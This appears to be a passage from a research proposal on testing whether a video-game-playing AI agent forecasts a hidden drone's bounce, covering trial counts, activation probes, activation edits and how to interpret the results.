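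At 3 pixels a frame, a drone that disappears d pixels from the wall ends up 30 − d pixels from it, as long as d is less than 30. Each extra pixel of starting distance should therefore bring the figure's stopping place one pixel closer to the wall. On a graph of stopping place against starting distance, an agent that applies the bounce rule has a slope of −1, one that freezes the drone has a slope of +1, and one that extrapolates in a straight line has a slope of 0 because it runs into the wall every time.

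Slopes in between are likely. In the hidden-ball game, Rajalingham and colleagues found that people and monkeys made larger errors when the ball moved further up or down while hidden, as if their estimates were biased towards its last visible height. An agent that gave three quarters of the weight to the correct forecast and one quarter to the last visible position would have a slope of −0.5. A negative slope would still be evidence of a forecast, since neither freezing nor a fixed guess produces one.

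*Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) includes a similar task, in which a robot places a goalpost so that a moving ball will roll into it. The policy learned only from demonstrations without movement, but in those demonstrations the goalpost already stood where it would block the ball. The policy is also a version of FastWAM, which learns to predict video, so success would not show that prediction can emerge from action training alone.

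### How many trials

An agent that ignores its history might still pass a pair by luck. Suppose it presses right with probability q whenever it sees the closed screen and the lit lamp. To pass, it has to press right in one trial and left in the other, which happens with probability q(1 − q). This is at most one quarter, when q is one half.

Suppose the researcher wants to detect an agent that passes 40% of pairs, which corresponds to choosing the correct button about 63% of the time. The number of pairs required is approximately

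n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is 0.25 and p₁ is 0.40. There are four kinds of pair: practised speeds, new speeds, different walls, and catching. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, each kind gets a quarter of that, which makes z₁ 2.24. For an 80% chance of detecting the agent, z₂ is 0.84. The result is 85 pairs of each kind.

With 100 pairs of each kind, the test has 800 trials, which take just over two hours in real time if each one fills the agent's 10-second history. The pairs should differ in details such as the background, because repeating one layout 100 times would mostly measure the same decision again. Yue and colleagues ran each model 16 times per game, which was reasonable for comparing scores but would be too few here. With 16 pairs of a single kind, the agent would have to pass at least 8 for the risk of a false positive to stay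 within 5%, and an agent with a true pass rate of 40% would do so only 28% of the time.

A larger sample also makes a negative result more useful. If the agent passes 25 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 34%, so a true rate of 40% is unlikely.

### Reading and changing the hidden position

The researcher can next train a probe to read the drone's current position from the network's activations, using only visible drones, because a probe trained on the hidden trials might calculate the bounce itself. The researcher then applies the probe unchanged while the screen is closed. For a drone that disappears at 12 pixels, the readings should go 12, 9, 6, 3, 0 and then back up to 18 if the network updates the position at every frame. If the network calculates the position only when the lamp lights, only the last readings will be right.

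The network might also store a hidden drone's position in a different form, which this probe would miss. A second probe, trained on hidden trials, could find it but needs an observation baseline. Suppose the drones move 3 pixels a frame and disappear at distances d spread evenly from 0 to 60 pixels. After 10 frames, their true position is |d − 30|. Plotted against d, this makes a V, and the best straight line through it is flat, so a linear probe given the exact value of d has an R² of zero. A clearly higher R² from the activations would show that the network has made the result of the bounce easier to read, though it might only have stored d in a form that lets the probe calculate the bounce.

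Where the probe succeeds matters, because one part of a network may hold information that another lacks. V-JEPA 2 has an encoder, which processes the visible video, and a predictor, which predicts what is missing. Xie and Alanwar closed a box over a ball and found that a probe could still detect the ball in the encoder's activations more than three seconds later. But half a second after the box closed, the same probe found the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs. Pixels2Play passes each decision through a single token before a smaller network turns it into button presses, so the researcher should probe that token as well as the earlier layers.

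To test whether the agent uses the position, the researcher edits its activations when the lamp lights, replacing those for "18 pixels from the wall" with those for "6 pixels". Random edits of the same size serve as a comparison. With the figure at 9 pixels, the replacement should change a dodge from right to left and a catch from left to right. If the activations simply meant "press left" or "press right", replacing them could not have these opposite effects.

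Editing the representation earlier can show whether the network carries the motion forward. Five frames after the screen closes, the drone that disappeared 12 pixels from the wall is 3 pixels from it and moving away, while the one that disappeared 24 pixels from the wall is 9 pixels from it and moving towards it. The table shows where the figure should stop in a catching trial if the researcher replaces some of the values in the first drone's representation with the second drone's.

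| Edit after five hidden frames | Represented state | Where the figure should stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 pixels from the wall, moving away | 18 |
| Position only | 9 pixels from the wall, moving away | 24 |
| Position and direction | 9 pixels from the wall, moving towards it | 6 |

Three different stopping places that match these predictions would be strong evidence of a forward model. If the edits have no effect, the result is less clear, because Pixels2Play can reuse its activations from earlier frames and might recalculate the position from frames the researcher did not edit.

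### What each result would support

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The agent dodges badly when the drone is visible, or when the screen covers an empty part of the rail | None about prediction |
| The copy trained on hidden drones also fails | The task is too hard for this network in its present form |
| The agent presses the same button in both trials of most pairs | No sign that it forecasts the bounce |
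| Its stopping place when catching has a slope near +1 | It remembers the last visible position but doesn't update it |
| It passes at 3 pixels a frame but not at new speeds | It probably learned a response to familiar cases |
| It passes at new speeds but not with different walls | It can allow for a bounce, but there is no sign that it uses the rule for each wall |
| It passes all the dodging tests but can't catch a hidden drone | Its predictive information may be tied to dodging, or it may not follow the instruction well enough |
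| It passes all the behavioural tests, but probes and edits find nothing | It uses information about where the drone will be, in an unknown form |
| Probes find the hidden position, but the agent fails to dodge or catch | The information is present, but the agent doesn't use it for this task |
| It passes all the behavioural tests, and edits change its dodges and catches as predicted | It has an implicit forward model of the drone |

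Even the last result would not show planning, because the agent only has to estimate where one object is and respond to it.

### How the test could mislead

The agent doesn't need to learn the bounce in the practice rounds, because stepping away from a visible drone is always enough. A failure would therefore be weak evidence about games in which players have to act early. The researcher could study such games by training another copy of the agent with a slower figure, which has to start moving before the drone stops. If only that copy passed, the need to act early would probably explain the difference. But the script for the slower figure would have to calculate where the drone was going, so the recorded presses would depend on a forecast.

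A success could also depend on earlier training. Pixels2Play was trained on recordings that include ball games such as *Blade Ball*, and it may have learned from those how moving objects behave. It would still have learned to predict from actions alone, but not from the drone game. Running the same test on a network trained only on the drone game would help show whether the earlier training was needed.

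Small flaws in the game could reveal the answer, such as a shadow showing through the screen or the lamp lighting one frame later on some trials. The researcher should compare the two frames in each pair pixel by pixel, and mirror half the layouts so that a general preference for one button doesn't affect the results.

Finally, a drone on a rail moves in one dimension and ignores the figure the agent controls. An agent could model the drone's bounces well and still be unable to predict an enemy that chases the figure. The researcher could test this by making the drone turn towards the figure whenever the figure moves. The drone's hidden position would then depend on the agent's button presses, so the agent would have to predict the effects of its actions as well as the drone's path.
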